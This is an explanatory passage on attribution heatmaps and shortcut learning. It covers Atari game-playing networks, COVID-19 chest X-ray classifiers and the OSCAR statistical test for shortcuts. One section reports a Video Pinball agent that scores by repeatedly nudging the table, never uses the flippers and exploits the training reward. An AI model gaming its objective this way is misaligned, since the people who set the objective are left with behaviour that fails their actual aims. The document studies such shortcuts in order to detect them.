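Like the CaffeNet networks, the MORPH networks had similar errors on familiar data and very different errors on other data. But after training on CACD2000, the network pre-trained on ImageNet did worse than the randomly initialized one on both MORPH and FG-NET. The benefit of general pre-training therefore depends on the training data and on what changes between training and testing. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about object recognition. Some of its 55 pre-trained networks did much better on sketches than their ordinary accuracy would predict, but on ImageNet-V2, another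 test set, none beat the prediction by more than 1.80 points.

Paplhám and Franc also trained networks on crops of just the eyes and mouth. On MORPH, these networks had an average error of 2.88 years, compared with 2.81 for networks trained on the whole head. The gap was larger on CLAP2016, at 5.06 years compared with 4.49. So on some datasets, a network can estimate age accurately from a small part of the face. Testing the networks trained on crops with a different alignment would be an easy way to check whether using less of the face makes them less robust.

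In *ModelDiff*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) made the full comparison between random and pre-trained starts, but on pictures of birds. Their method finds groups of test images for which two training procedures rely on different training examples. A person guesses what the images in a group have in common, then tests the guess by adding that feature to other pictures. Adding a small yellow patch raised the average confidence in "landbird" by 12 points in networks trained from scratch, but slightly lowered it in networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Adding a human face to the background raised it by up to 4 points in the pre-trained networks, but had no significant effect on the others. Pre-training had removed one shortcut and introduced another, so even if an experiment on Adience showed that pre-trained networks depended less on eyebrows, they might still have picked up other shortcuts from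 ImageNet.

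## Following one game-playing network through training

The comparisons so far were between separately trained models, but the same approach works for copies of one network saved at different points in training. The copies share an architecture, so if the analyst also uses the same inputs and attribution rules, any change in the heatmaps must come from the weights. Lapuschkin and colleagues made this comparison in 2019 with networks that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, an early home console.

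These networks score actions instead of classes. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points. The network receives the last four frames in greyscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It scores four actions: moving left, moving right, pressing the fire button and doing nothing. Each score predicts the long-term reward of taking that action now. The network usually takes the action with the highest score, and LRP explains that score.

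The network learns from its own games. It stores each step in a replay memory, which normally holds the last million steps. Training repeatedly draws random steps from this memory and adjusts the weights to make the predicted rewards more accurate.

### How relevance moved to the tunnel

Good Breakout players dig a tunnel through one side of the wall. Once the ball gets above the bricks, it bounces between them and the ceiling and scores quickly without touching the paddle.

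To find out when a network learns this, Lapuschkin and colleagues trained one for 200 epochs of 100,000 updates each and saved a copy after every epoch. A beginner rarely gets far enough to dig a tunnel, so they didn't let each copy play its own game. They recorded frames from a game played by a fully trained network and gave the same frames to all 200 copies. They then measured the relevance on the ball, the paddle and the tunnel, which they defined as the cleared parts of the leftmost and rightmost columns of bricks. For each object, they calculated

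$$r = \frac{R_{\text{obj}} / A_{\text{obj}}}{R_{\text{all}} / A_{\text{all}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{obj}}$ and $A_{\text{obj}}$ are the object's relevance and its number of pixels, and $R_{\text{all}}$ and $A_{\text{all}}$ are the same quantities for the whole frame. A value of 1 means the object has the same relevance per pixel as the whole frame. If a tunnel of 72 pixels has 5% of the relevance in a frame of 7,056 pixels, r is 0.05 × 98 = 4.9. Better-trained networks predict higher rewards, which raises the relevance of everything, and dividing by $R_{\text{all}}$ also corrects for this.

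Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged the results over six training runs. Relevance on the ball rose first, before the networks could play even moderately well. Relevance on the paddle rose a few epochs later, perhaps because the paddle affects the score only indirectly, by keeping the ball in play. Relevance on the tunnel began to rise after 40 to 50 epochs and levelled off around epoch 80. The researchers also varied the architecture and the size of the replay memory.

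| Change to the network | Effect on ball and paddle | Effect on tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of 50,000 steps | Not described | Relevance rose earlier and more gradually, and ended lower |
| Memory of 5 million steps | Not described | Relevance rose later and more abruptly, and ended higher |
| One convolutional layer fewer | Relevance rose about 5 epochs later | Relevance rose in two stages and ended higher |
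| One fully connected layer fewer | Relevance rose very early | Never became important |

They suggest that a large memory delays the change because it stays full of poorly played early games for longer. A small memory replaces those games sooner but holds too few examples of skilled play. The network with only one fully connected layer returned about three-quarters of the balls, so its own games probably included few tunnels.

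Relevance on the tunnel may mean only that the network predicts many points once a tunnel exists, so these results don't show that the networks chose moves to target it. The four actions usually have nearly the same score, except when the ball is about to reach the paddle. If the scores are 10.0 for moving left and 10.1 for moving right, LRP explains the whole 10.1 rather than the 0.1 difference between them.

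In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) studied networks that had one set of outputs for choosing an action and another output for predicting the reward, so they could examine the two separately. They blurred one small patch of the frame at a time and measured how much each kind of output changed, using copies of the networks saved ten million frames apart during training. In their example frames from Breakout, the reward prediction became sensitive to the upper left corner, where a tunnel might go, while the choice of action became sensitive to the ball and paddle.

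More training also left the 2019 networks with a gap in their skills. After losing a ball late in the game, a fully trained network could stall with its paddle half hidden at the right edge. Moving right changed nothing on the screen, so the network kept choosing it until the program picked a random action. Relevance on the paddle was minimal during the stall. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training examples in which the wall was almost gone.

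### Scoring at pinball without the flippers

In Video Pinball, the player can hit the ball with flippers or nudge the table, but too much nudging causes a penalized "tilt". Lapuschkin and colleagues found that after long training, the network's relevance was concentrated on a few high-scoring parts of the table, with essentially none on the flippers.

The network controlled the ball only by nudging. It first sent the ball through a pipe at the top right four times, which earned an extra ball. During this stage, icons at the bottom of the screen that counted the passes had high relevance. After the fourth pass, the relevance moved from the icons to a pipe at the top left, and the network nudged the ball back and forth through that pipe indefinitely without causing a tilt.

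Judged by its score alone, the network would seem to play pinball very well. A log of its actions would be enough to show that it never used the flippers, but the heatmaps also indicate that it didn't use their position to choose its actions. One could test this directly by erasing the flippers from the frames and checking whether the action scores change.

Unlike the copyright tag on the horse pictures, nudging achieves the goal set in training, which was to score points in this game. It is a problem only if the developers wanted a network that could play pinball on other tables. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that a real table would tilt after a few strong nudges, and that an update to the game could make the strategy useless.

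### Why gradients missed the tunnel

Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the Breakout analysis with gradient sensitivity, using the same six series of networks. The gradients gave the tunnel no weight at any stage of training, so this method alone would not have revealed the change of strategy. The gradients were also strongest around the ball instead of on it. The researchers explain that the gradient marks where the ball would have to be to change the predicted reward most.

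The two methods can disagree because a gradient measures the effect of a small change, while LRP divides up the score. Suppose a trained network predicts a reward of 4 when the wall is unbroken and 10 when it has a tunnel, and slightly brightening a tunnel pixel doesn't change the prediction, so the gradient there is zero. A decomposition has to account for the whole 10, and integrated gradients with the unbroken wall as the baseline would give the tunnel 6. If an early copy of the network predicted 4 for both pictures, the tunnel's share would rise from 0 to 6 during training, while its gradient could be zero throughout.

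LRP can also give relevance to an input that has no effect on the score. Suppose the inputs for the ball and the tunnel are both 1. Hidden unit H adds them to get 2, hidden unit K copies the tunnel input to get 1, and the score is H − K = 1. The tunnel input cancels out, so removing it doesn't change the score, and its gradient is zero. But the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which the researchers used for the Atari networks, ignores K's negative contribution and gives all the relevance to H, which passes half to the ball and half to the tunnel. The basic rule would correctly have given the tunnel zero relevance.

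The position of the relevance is uncertain too. The lowest layer's filters are 8 by 8 pixels, wider than a tunnel one brick across in the shrunken frames. The squared-weights rule in this layer also does not depend on the pixel values. Some of the relevance on the tunnel may therefore come from the bricks or wall beside it.

The rise in relevance could therefore be a real change that the gradients missed, or partly a product of the LRP rules. To help decide between these explanations, one could fill in the tunnel in the recorded frames and measure how much each saved copy's scores fall.

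### Moving the tunnel to another part of the wall

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested a similar claim by changing the game. They used *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018), a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers stop a game, rearrange its objects and continue. Their network's heatmap was bright around a tunnel, which might suggest that the network had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel.

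Atrey and colleagues reflected the bricks from left to right, once alone and once with the ball and paddle. They also shifted the bricks sideways by various distances, with the ball and paddle either in their original positions or at the far left. The bright area did not reliably follow the tunnel. With the ball and paddle in their original positions, the tunnel became less prominent in the heatmap when the bricks moved left and more prominent when they moved right. They conclude that the original brightness depended heavily on location, so it was not a response to tunnels in general.

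The heatmaps in this study came from gradients, blurring patches and masking whole objects. The researchers did not test LRP, and they used a different network from those in the 2019 study, so the result doesn't show that the LRP measurements were wrong. But it does affect how to interpret them, because Lapuschkin and colleagues measured relevance only in the outermost columns of the wall. Their numbers would look the same whether a network had learned about tunnels or about gaps at the edges.

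The result also doesn't show that the heatmaps Atrey and colleagues tested were inaccurate. If a network has learned to value a gap only in one place, an accurate heatmap should change when the gap moves. Foley and colleagues had already found evidence of such habits without using heatmaps. They gave two trained networks boards with a tunnel that was complete except for one brick, and measured how long each took to hit that brick. They repeated this for every brick in the wall. Both networks sent the ball to their usual places regardless of the layout. The one trained for 10 million steps preferred the right side, and the one trained for 50 million preferred the centre column.

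Atrey and colleagues also tested two claims about Amidar, a game in which the player crosses a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was bright in the heatmaps, so they altered it in four ways, such as fixing it at one value or resetting it at intervals. The alterations reduced the network's rewards by different amounts, but the score's brightness followed nearly the same course each time. The network can therefore behave quite differently while its heatmaps stay similar. The researchers also found no substantial relationship between the enemies' brightness and their distance from the player, although closer enemies had seemed brighter when they watched the heatmaps. Moving the enemies had almost no effect.

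Such checks were rare. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used heatmaps to interpret game-playing networks, and only three came with further experimental evidence. They recommend forming hypotheses from heatmaps and then testing them with experiments.

### Changing the colour of the bricks

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) combined LRP with such an experiment. They trained networks with the same architecture using four learning algorithms, and tracked how relevance was divided among the objects in a fixed set of 50 inputs. Two of the algorithms, DQN (which Lapuschkin and colleagues used) and QR-DQN, use a replay memory, while the other two, A2C and PPO, learn only from recent play.

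In Breakout, relevance moved from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle in all the networks before their performance noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share rose to about 60% in the DQN and QR-DQN networks but remained at about 20% in the others. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN networks lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO networks played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of the networks. Scores on the unaltered game would not have revealed QR-DQN's weakness, because it scored about as well as A2C and PPO.

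The size of the replay memory explains part of the difference. With larger memories, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to about 60%. This resembles the 2019 finding that a larger memory led to more relevance on the tunnel, although the tunnel and the bricks around it are different parts of the picture. DQN networks with smaller memories were also more robust to the new colour. This effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and there were only three networks for each memory size.

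Gradients and two other attribution methods also showed that the DQN and QR-DQN networks relied heavily on the bricks. Gradients can therefore reveal some changes during training, even though they missed the tunnel in 2019. The exact shares of relevance varied between methods and can also depend on an object's size. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in a version of Pong, the ball had much more relevance even before training began. A change in share over time on the same frames is therefore stronger evidence of learning than a high share at one moment.

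The colour test confirms that the DQN and QR-DQN networks depended on how the bricks looked. It doesn't show whether they used the bricks to aim the ball, predict the reward or recognise a familiar screen.

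## Shortcuts in medical scan classifiers and a statistical test for them

Recolouring the bricks in Breakout revealed a weakness that was not apparent from scores on the normal game. In medicine, researchers usually look for such weaknesses by testing a classifier on scans from hospitals that did not supply its training data.

In 2020, several research groups reported that neural networks could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and found that the networks relied heavily on features unrelated to the disease.

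### How pooling two sources creates a shortcut

Because the disease was new, few radiographs of it were available for training. Many groups took their positive cases from one source and their negative cases from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, then predicts the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding. Janizek explained to the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2021), that this confounding lets a model learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

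Suppose a dataset has 1,000 radiographs from each of two sources. If every radiograph from the first source is positive and every one from the second is negative, a classifier can be right every time by recognising only the source. If 90% of the first source and 10% of the second are positive, the same classifier is right 90% of the time. If half of each source is positive, it does no better than guessing. As with the horse tags, testing on held-out images from the same sources can't reveal such a shortcut.

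DeGrave and colleagues built two datasets of this kind.

| | Source of negative cases | Source of positive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | ChestX-ray14: 112,120 radiographs from one hospital in the United States | GitHub-COVID: 408 radiographs, mostly cropped from scientific publications |
| Dataset II | PadChest: 96,270 radiographs from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | BIMCV-COVID-19+: 1,596 radiographs from several hospitals in the same region |

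Dataset I is modeled on the data used in the earlier studies. Dataset II should be less prone to shortcuts, since both of its sources come from the same region and the same research team published them. But the sources still cover different hospitals and periods.

### Scores on outside hospitals

The main network was DenseNet-121, a deep image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet. The researchers measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random positive image gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

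DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on held-out images from the same dataset and on images from the other one. They report average AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on images from the same dataset. On images from the other dataset, the averages fell to 0.76 and 0.70, so the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing. The drop occurred even when the networks were trained on Dataset II, which was supposedly safer.

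A drop in performance on outside data can have causes other than shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. Simpler models had the same problem, so the network's size was not the cause. The label could also have meant different things in different datasets. Images from publications probably show visible signs of COVID-19 more often, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person's lungs can look normal. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

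### What the heatmaps and edited radiographs showed

To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers computed heatmaps with expected gradients, a method like integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of one. The baselines were COVID-negative radiographs from the training data, so the heatmaps show what makes an image's score differ from a typical negative score.

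The lungs sometimes had high attributions, which may reflect real signs of disease. Laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body, also had high attributions, as did arrows that appeared only in the GitHub-COVID images. So did the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, although radiologists don't routinely use them to assess COVID-19. In one positive radiograph, the highest attributions were in the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

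DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The networks learned to turn negative radiographs into ones that looked positive, and the reverse. They changed how opaque the lungs were, as a real infection would, but they often also added or removed laterality markers and altered the image borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class. The changes therefore included features the classifiers relied on, but because several features changed together, this result can't show how much each one mattered.

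The researchers therefore edited single features by hand. They swapped the laterality markers between one positive and one negative radiograph. In another negative radiograph, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images. They measured the effect in log odds, where zero means a predicted probability of 50%.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability of COVID-19 after |
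|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image given the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 98.8% |
| Negative image given the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 49.8% |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.8% |

The second edit raised the predicted probability from about one in a million to almost exactly one half. As a control, the researchers made 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size. For the positive image, none of the random edits lowered the score as much as the marker did. For each of the other two edits, only four of the 1,000 random edits raised it as much.

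The markers and the shoulders affect the score, but none of the three edits moved the probability across 50%, so the networks must also have been using other features in these images. The published examples include only a few radiographs, so they don't show how often a marker would change a diagnosis.

### Shortcuts that also work at other hospitals

A classifier can pass a test on outside data and still use a shortcut, if the shortcut exists in that data too. One possible shortcut is the projection, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body. In an anterior-posterior (AP) image they pass from front to back, and in a posterior-anterior (PA) image from back to front. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise the projection or the patient's sex at some hospitals could also do so at others.

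Dataset II shows how much such a shortcut could achieve. In its positive source, 58.1% of the radiographs are AP, compared with 4.7% in its negative source. A classifier that gave every AP image a high score and every PA image a low one would get an AUC of about 0.77 without using the lungs, which is as good as the better of the two outside results.

Projection alone probably doesn't explain those results, because its correlation with the label reverses between the datasets. In Dataset I, AP images make up 26% of the positive source and 40% of the negative one, so learning this pattern would push a network toward the wrong label on Dataset II. Patient position is a better candidate, since DeGrave and colleagues found that it differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets.

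They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible because performance dropped sharply on outside data and some shortcuts may have carried over to that data, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts. Measuring this would require outside images in which position, projection and sex were unrelated to the disease.

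### OSCAR and its three models

Heatmaps can show people that a classifier relies on a laterality marker, because people can recognise the marker. Reliance on a patient's sex is harder to see, because networks can predict sex from scans using features that may not be visible to a person. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces visual comparison with a statistical test called OSCAR.

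OSCAR tests whether a classifier relies on the same parts of the image as a model trained to recognise an attribute such as sex. It compares three models, shown here for the experiment on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs.

| Model | What it predicts | Training images in the CelebA experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Test model (TS), the one being audited | Blond hair | 4,975 blond women, 4,975 non-blond men, 25 non-blond women, 25 blond men |
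| Baseline model (BA) | Blond hair | 2,500 blond women, 2,500 non-blond men, 2,500 non-blond women, 1,374 blond men |
| Sensitive attribute model (SA) | Gender | The same images as BA |

Gender predicts hair colour almost perfectly in TS's training data, so TS can use it as a shortcut. Gender is much less useful in BA's data. If TS relies more than BA does on the regions SA uses, TS is probably using gender.

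The procedure first computes a heatmap from each model for every test image. By default it uses Grad-CAM, an attribution method that combines the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients, into a coarse heatmap. The procedure then divides each heatmap into the same blocks, averages the attributions within each block and ranks the blocks, with 1 for the most important. Using ranks removes differences in scale between the models' attributions.

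Next, OSCAR takes each block's median rank over all the test images. For example, if the block around the mouth ranks first, first and third in three photographs, its median rank is 1. Each model's list of median ranks is called its rank profile.

The simplest comparison would be to correlate TS's profile with SA's. But two face classifiers may agree merely because neither uses the background. OSCAR therefore also computes a partial correlation, which measures how far TS and SA agree beyond what BA can explain. It fits a straight line that predicts TS's ranks from BA's, and another that predicts SA's ranks from BA's. If $e_{TS,r}$ and $e_{SA,r}$ are the differences between the actual and predicted ranks of block $r$, the partial correlation is

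$$\rho = \frac{\sum_r e_{TS,r}\,e_{SA,r}}{\sqrt{\sum_r e_{TS,r}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_r e_{SA,r}^2}}$$

### An example with five blocks

Suppose a face photograph has only five blocks, and the three models have these median ranks.

| Block | BA rank | SA rank | TS rank | $e_{SA}$ | $e_{TS}$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Eyes | 2 | 2 | 3 | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.28 |
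| Mouth | 3 | 1 | 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 4.00 |
| Neck | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Background | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

The line for TS predicts a rank of 0.9 + 0.7 × BA's rank. For the mouth this is 3, but the actual rank is 1, so the difference is −2. The line for SA, 1.2 + 0.6 × BA's rank, also predicts 3 for the mouth. The products of the TS and SA differences add up to 4.8, and the squared differences add up to 5.1 for TS and 6.4 for SA, so the partial correlation is 4.8/√(5.1 × 6.4) = 0.84.

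The products also show how much each region contributes to the agreement. Here the mouth contributes 4.0 of the total 4.8. OSCAR rescales these contributions and draws them as a map of the regions that may contain the shortcut.

A second test model, with the ranks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, shows why BA is needed. Its ordinary correlation with SA is 0.5, mostly because both models rank the neck and background low, as BA does. This correlation alone might suggest a shortcut, but the partial correlation with SA is −0.11, which gives no sign of one.

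A permutation test then estimates how often a correlation this strong would arise by chance. It repeatedly shuffles the ranks among the blocks and recomputes the correlation. With five blocks, the first TS profile has 120 possible orders, and 22 of them give a partial correlation of at least 0.84 in absolute value. The p-value is 22/120, or 0.18, so even a correlation this high is not significant with so few blocks. OSCAR uses many more blocks and 10,000 random shuffles.

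The p-values may be too small, because shuffling treats the blocks as independent, while neighbouring blocks in a smooth heatmap tend to have similar ranks. For images of this size, the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, one of the networks in the study, has only 7 × 7 positions, so enlarging its Grad-CAM heatmap and dividing it into hundreds of blocks adds no information. Achara and colleagues also estimate the uncertainty by resampling the test images 10,000 times, which avoids this problem.

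### Results on faces, chest radiographs and brain scans

Besides CelebA, Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on two medical datasets. The tasks were to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest radiographs from CheXpert and Alzheimer's disease in three-dimensional brain scans from ADNI. For both datasets, they chose the training images so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis.

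| Dataset | Network | Partial correlation between TS and SA |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet50 | 0.96–0.97 |
| CelebA | InceptionV3 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert | ResNet50 | 0.90–0.92 |
| CheXpert | InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.80 |
| ADNI | 3D ResNet50 | 0.89 |

The ranges cover different ways of dividing the images into blocks, including regular grids and irregular regions that follow the edges in the images. For the brain scans, the researchers used 95 regions from an anatomical atlas.

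High correlations are only useful if they disappear when there is no shortcut. To test this on CelebA and CheXpert, the researchers gradually raised the share of training images that contradicted the shortcut from 0.5% to 40%. In CelebA, these included images of blond men. Accuracy in the worst-performing group improved, and the partial correlation fell. This is better evidence than high correlations alone, because the researchers controlled the strength of the shortcut.

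The correlation also distinguished relying on gender from merely encoding it. A simple linear classifier could predict gender from BA's internal features almost as well as from TS's, with AUCs of 0.972 and 0.982 for ResNet50 on CelebA, yet BA performed much better on the worst group. A network can therefore encode an attribute without using it much for its task.

Random seeds made little difference. Achara and colleagues trained the models with 100 seeds, and the partial correlations on CelebA were highly stable for ResNet50 and InceptionV3. But stability depended on the network and the attribution method. LRP gave more stable results than Grad-CAM for VGG16, while Grad-CAM was more stable for MobileNetV3, a smaller network.

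The test was less sensitive on CheXpert, where the signs of sex are probably more diffuse. The agreement between TS and SA came largely from the lower part of the face on CelebA but was spread across the image on CheXpert, perhaps partly because the shadow of breast tissue covers a large area. The researchers acknowledge that the spread may have another cause, since fluid doesn't always collect in the same place and BA's median ranks may therefore describe individual radiographs poorly. As the shortcut weakened, the partial correlation fell clearly, but the ordinary correlation between TS and SA hardly changed, and neither did a variant that removes BA's influence only from TS's ranks.

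The ADNI result is weaker for other reasons. SA recognised sex with only 79.3% accuracy, so its heatmaps are less reliable for locating signs of sex. TS's training data included only two women with Alzheimer's disease and four men without it, and there were too few patients to balance BA's data fully.

The researchers intervened in the trained network, without retraining it, by reducing the influence of the regions shared with SA and increasing that of the regions shared with BA. The table shows accuracy in the worst group, with a control in which they shuffled the map of regions.

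| Dataset and network | Before | After | With shuffled maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| CheXpert, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

For ResNet50 on CelebA, the improvement is strong evidence that OSCAR found regions that mattered. On CheXpert the change was small, and for InceptionV3 it was slightly harmful. A shortcut that covers most of the image could explain this, since it would leave no separate region to turn down.

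### Shortcuts that differ between images

OSCAR combines all the test images before it compares the models, which can hide a shortcut that occurs in only some images. Using the median makes this problem severe. If a tag makes one block the most important in 20% of the images, and the same block ranks 200th in the rest, its median rank is 200. A tag as common as the one on the horse pictures could therefore disappear completely from the combined ranking. A shortcut can also disappear if its position varies between images, so OSCAR needs images that are at least roughly aligned.

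*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) addressed this by comparing the three models on each image separately. It computes two scores per image. Shortcut alignment is OSCAR's partial correlation between TS and SA, with BA's influence removed. Task alignment is the partial correlation between TS and BA, with SA's influence removed. For each score, a map shows which blocks contribute to it.

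The method keeps only the positive contributions and joins the two maps into one list of numbers for each image. It then uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each list as a mixture of a few recurring patterns. Achara and colleagues chose eight patterns, which they call shortcut groups. An image can belong partly to several groups. A person can inspect each group's average maps and most typical images but, as with the clustering of heatmaps, must still decide what each pattern is.

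A positive contribution doesn't necessarily mean TS relies on that block. In the five-block example, hair contributes 0.48 because TS and SA both rank it lower than BA's ranks would predict. Achara and colleagues warn about this and found that the blocks both models ranked higher than expected gave the clearest pictures.

They tested the method on CelebA, CheXpert and three other datasets with shortcuts they had introduced by choosing which images to train on. Waterbirds has pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Camelyon17 has microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several medical centres, and ISIC2019 has photographs of skin lesions from different collections. For each dataset, they trained a ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and learns how to combine information from them.

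In one of the ViT's groups on CelebA, nine of the ten most typical images showed men, eight showed people with blond hair, and the classifier got nine wrong. This is the mistake one would expect from a classifier that had learned that blond people are women. However, the group is not representative, because the researchers chose to show the two groups with the highest error rates among their ten most typical images.

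### Do the groups help to find mistakes?

To test whether the groups help find errors, Achara and colleagues learned the groups and their error rates on half of the test images. They used these to rank the other half by risk, then counted how many of the classifier's errors were in the top 20%. A random choice would find 20% of the errors. The table compares the groups with a simpler ranking that puts images with the lowest task alignment first. The last column shows groups that also keep the negative contributions.

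| Dataset | Network | Groups | Low task alignment only | Groups with negative contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ViT | 63.5% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| CelebA | ResNet50 | 59.3% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| CheXpert | ViT | 57.1% | 60.8% | 61.1% |
| CheXpert | ResNet50 | 40.2% | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| Waterbirds | ViT | 48.1% | 46.2% | 52.5% |
| Waterbirds | ResNet50 | 73.8% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| Camelyon17 | ViT | 43.4% | 55.3% | 54.8% |
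| Camelyon17 | ResNet50 | 46.2% | 53.6% | 54.1% |
| ISIC2019 | ViT | 40.2% | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| ISIC2019 | ResNet50 | 31.5% | 34.5% | 38.5% |

The groups always did much better than chance, but the single task alignment score did even better in nine of the ten cases. When the negative contributions were added, the groups did slightly better than the score in nine of the ten. Someone who only wants to find errors could therefore use the simpler score and lose little. The main advantage of the groups is that they show which patterns the errors share.

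Ranking by shortcut alignment alone found 17% to 37% of the errors, and in several cases did no better than chance. The errors were easier to find by looking for images where TS did not use BA's regions than by looking for images where it used SA's.

The choice of images also depended on the particular trained models. When the researchers repeated the training, 26% to 53% of the selected images were the same, compared with 20% expected by chance. Retraining only BA or SA left the groups' maps very similar.

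### Masking regions and changing the network's features

To test whether the maps mark regions that affect predictions, Achara and colleagues first covered 12.5% of each image. Covering the regions with the highest task contribution usually lowered accuracy the most. For ResNet50 on Waterbirds, it lowered accuracy by 26.5 points, compared with 8.7 for random regions. Covering the shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

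This suggests that the task maps were largely correct, but the evidence for the shortcut maps is mixed. If covering a shortcut stops the classifier from using it, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups should narrow. The gap widened in seven of the ten cases, although random masks widened it more in five of those seven. The covering itself may have disturbed the networks.

The researchers then changed the network's internal features instead of the image. If $s$ and $t$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the task at a location, both between 0 and 1, the intervention multiplies the features there by

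$$\gamma = (1 - s)(1 + t)$$

The method doubles the features at a location used only for the task and sets them to zero at one with full shortcut strength. Before calculating $s$ and $t$, it removes the part the shortcut and task maps share, to avoid suppressing useful evidence just because it overlaps with a shortcut.

The strengths can come from one map for the whole dataset, from the groups or from each image's own maps. Comparing these three versions directly tests the objection to dataset averages. The table shows by how many percentage points each version narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups.

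| Dataset | Network | Original gap | Dataset map | Group maps | Image maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet50 | 27.6 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| CelebA | ViT | 23.7 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| CheXpert | ResNet50 | 41.4 | −3.0 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| CheXpert | ViT | 36.9 | 5.4 | 12.8 | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet50 | 24.2 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Waterbirds | ViT | 41.6 | 6.2 | 9.7 | 3.4 |
| Camelyon17 | ResNet50 | 39.8 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
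| Camelyon17 | ViT | 31.6 | −0.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| ISIC2019 | ResNet50 | 25.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| ISIC2019 | ViT | 38.2 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The group maps did better than the dataset map in all ten cases, which supports the objection. They usually did better than the image maps too, perhaps because averaging similar images removes noise. Each figure is an average over four trained models, and some results varied widely between models. The 12.8 for CheXpert, for example, has a standard deviation of 7.6.

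A single intervention left most of the gap, and repeating it with newly computed maps narrowed the gap further in some cases. After five rounds with the group maps, the ViT's gap had narrowed by 20.3 points on CheXpert, with almost no loss of accuracy, but by only 6.6 points on Camelyon17. Differences between medical centres may come from the scanner or the tissue staining, which affect the whole image, so turning down some regions can't remove them.

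### The attribute has to be named first

OSCAR can test only for a shortcut that someone already suspects. The auditor has to name an attribute, such as sex, and have a label for it on every training image. The 2026 method has the same requirement, and its experiments test one attribute at a time. Achara and colleagues suggest first searching for groups of images with many errors, then testing the attributes these groups have in common. Clustering a single model's heatmaps could also suggest attributes to test, since it needs no labels for them.

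The baseline model also needs a training set with enough images of every combination of attribute and class. The COVID-19 datasets could not meet this requirement for the most important attribute, the source of the image. ChestX-ray14 contains no COVID-19 cases, so Dataset I could not provide a baseline training set in which source and disease were unrelated. OSCAR could still test for projection, because both sources include AP and PA images.

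## Flaws inherited from general-purpose pre-trained image models

OSCAR requires naming an attribute to test, which is hard when the model has no fixed task. Many developers now take a large general-purpose model, often called a foundation model, and leave its weights unchanged. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the developers train only a small classifier on those numbers. One model can support many classifiers, including ones for tasks its original developers never considered.

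A shortcut in the representation can pass to every classifier built on it, and correcting one classifier does not correct the others. Attribution also needs a new starting point, because many general-purpose models learn without class labels and so have no score for "horse" or "boat" that LRP could pass back through the layers. The individual numbers in a representation also rarely have an obvious meaning.

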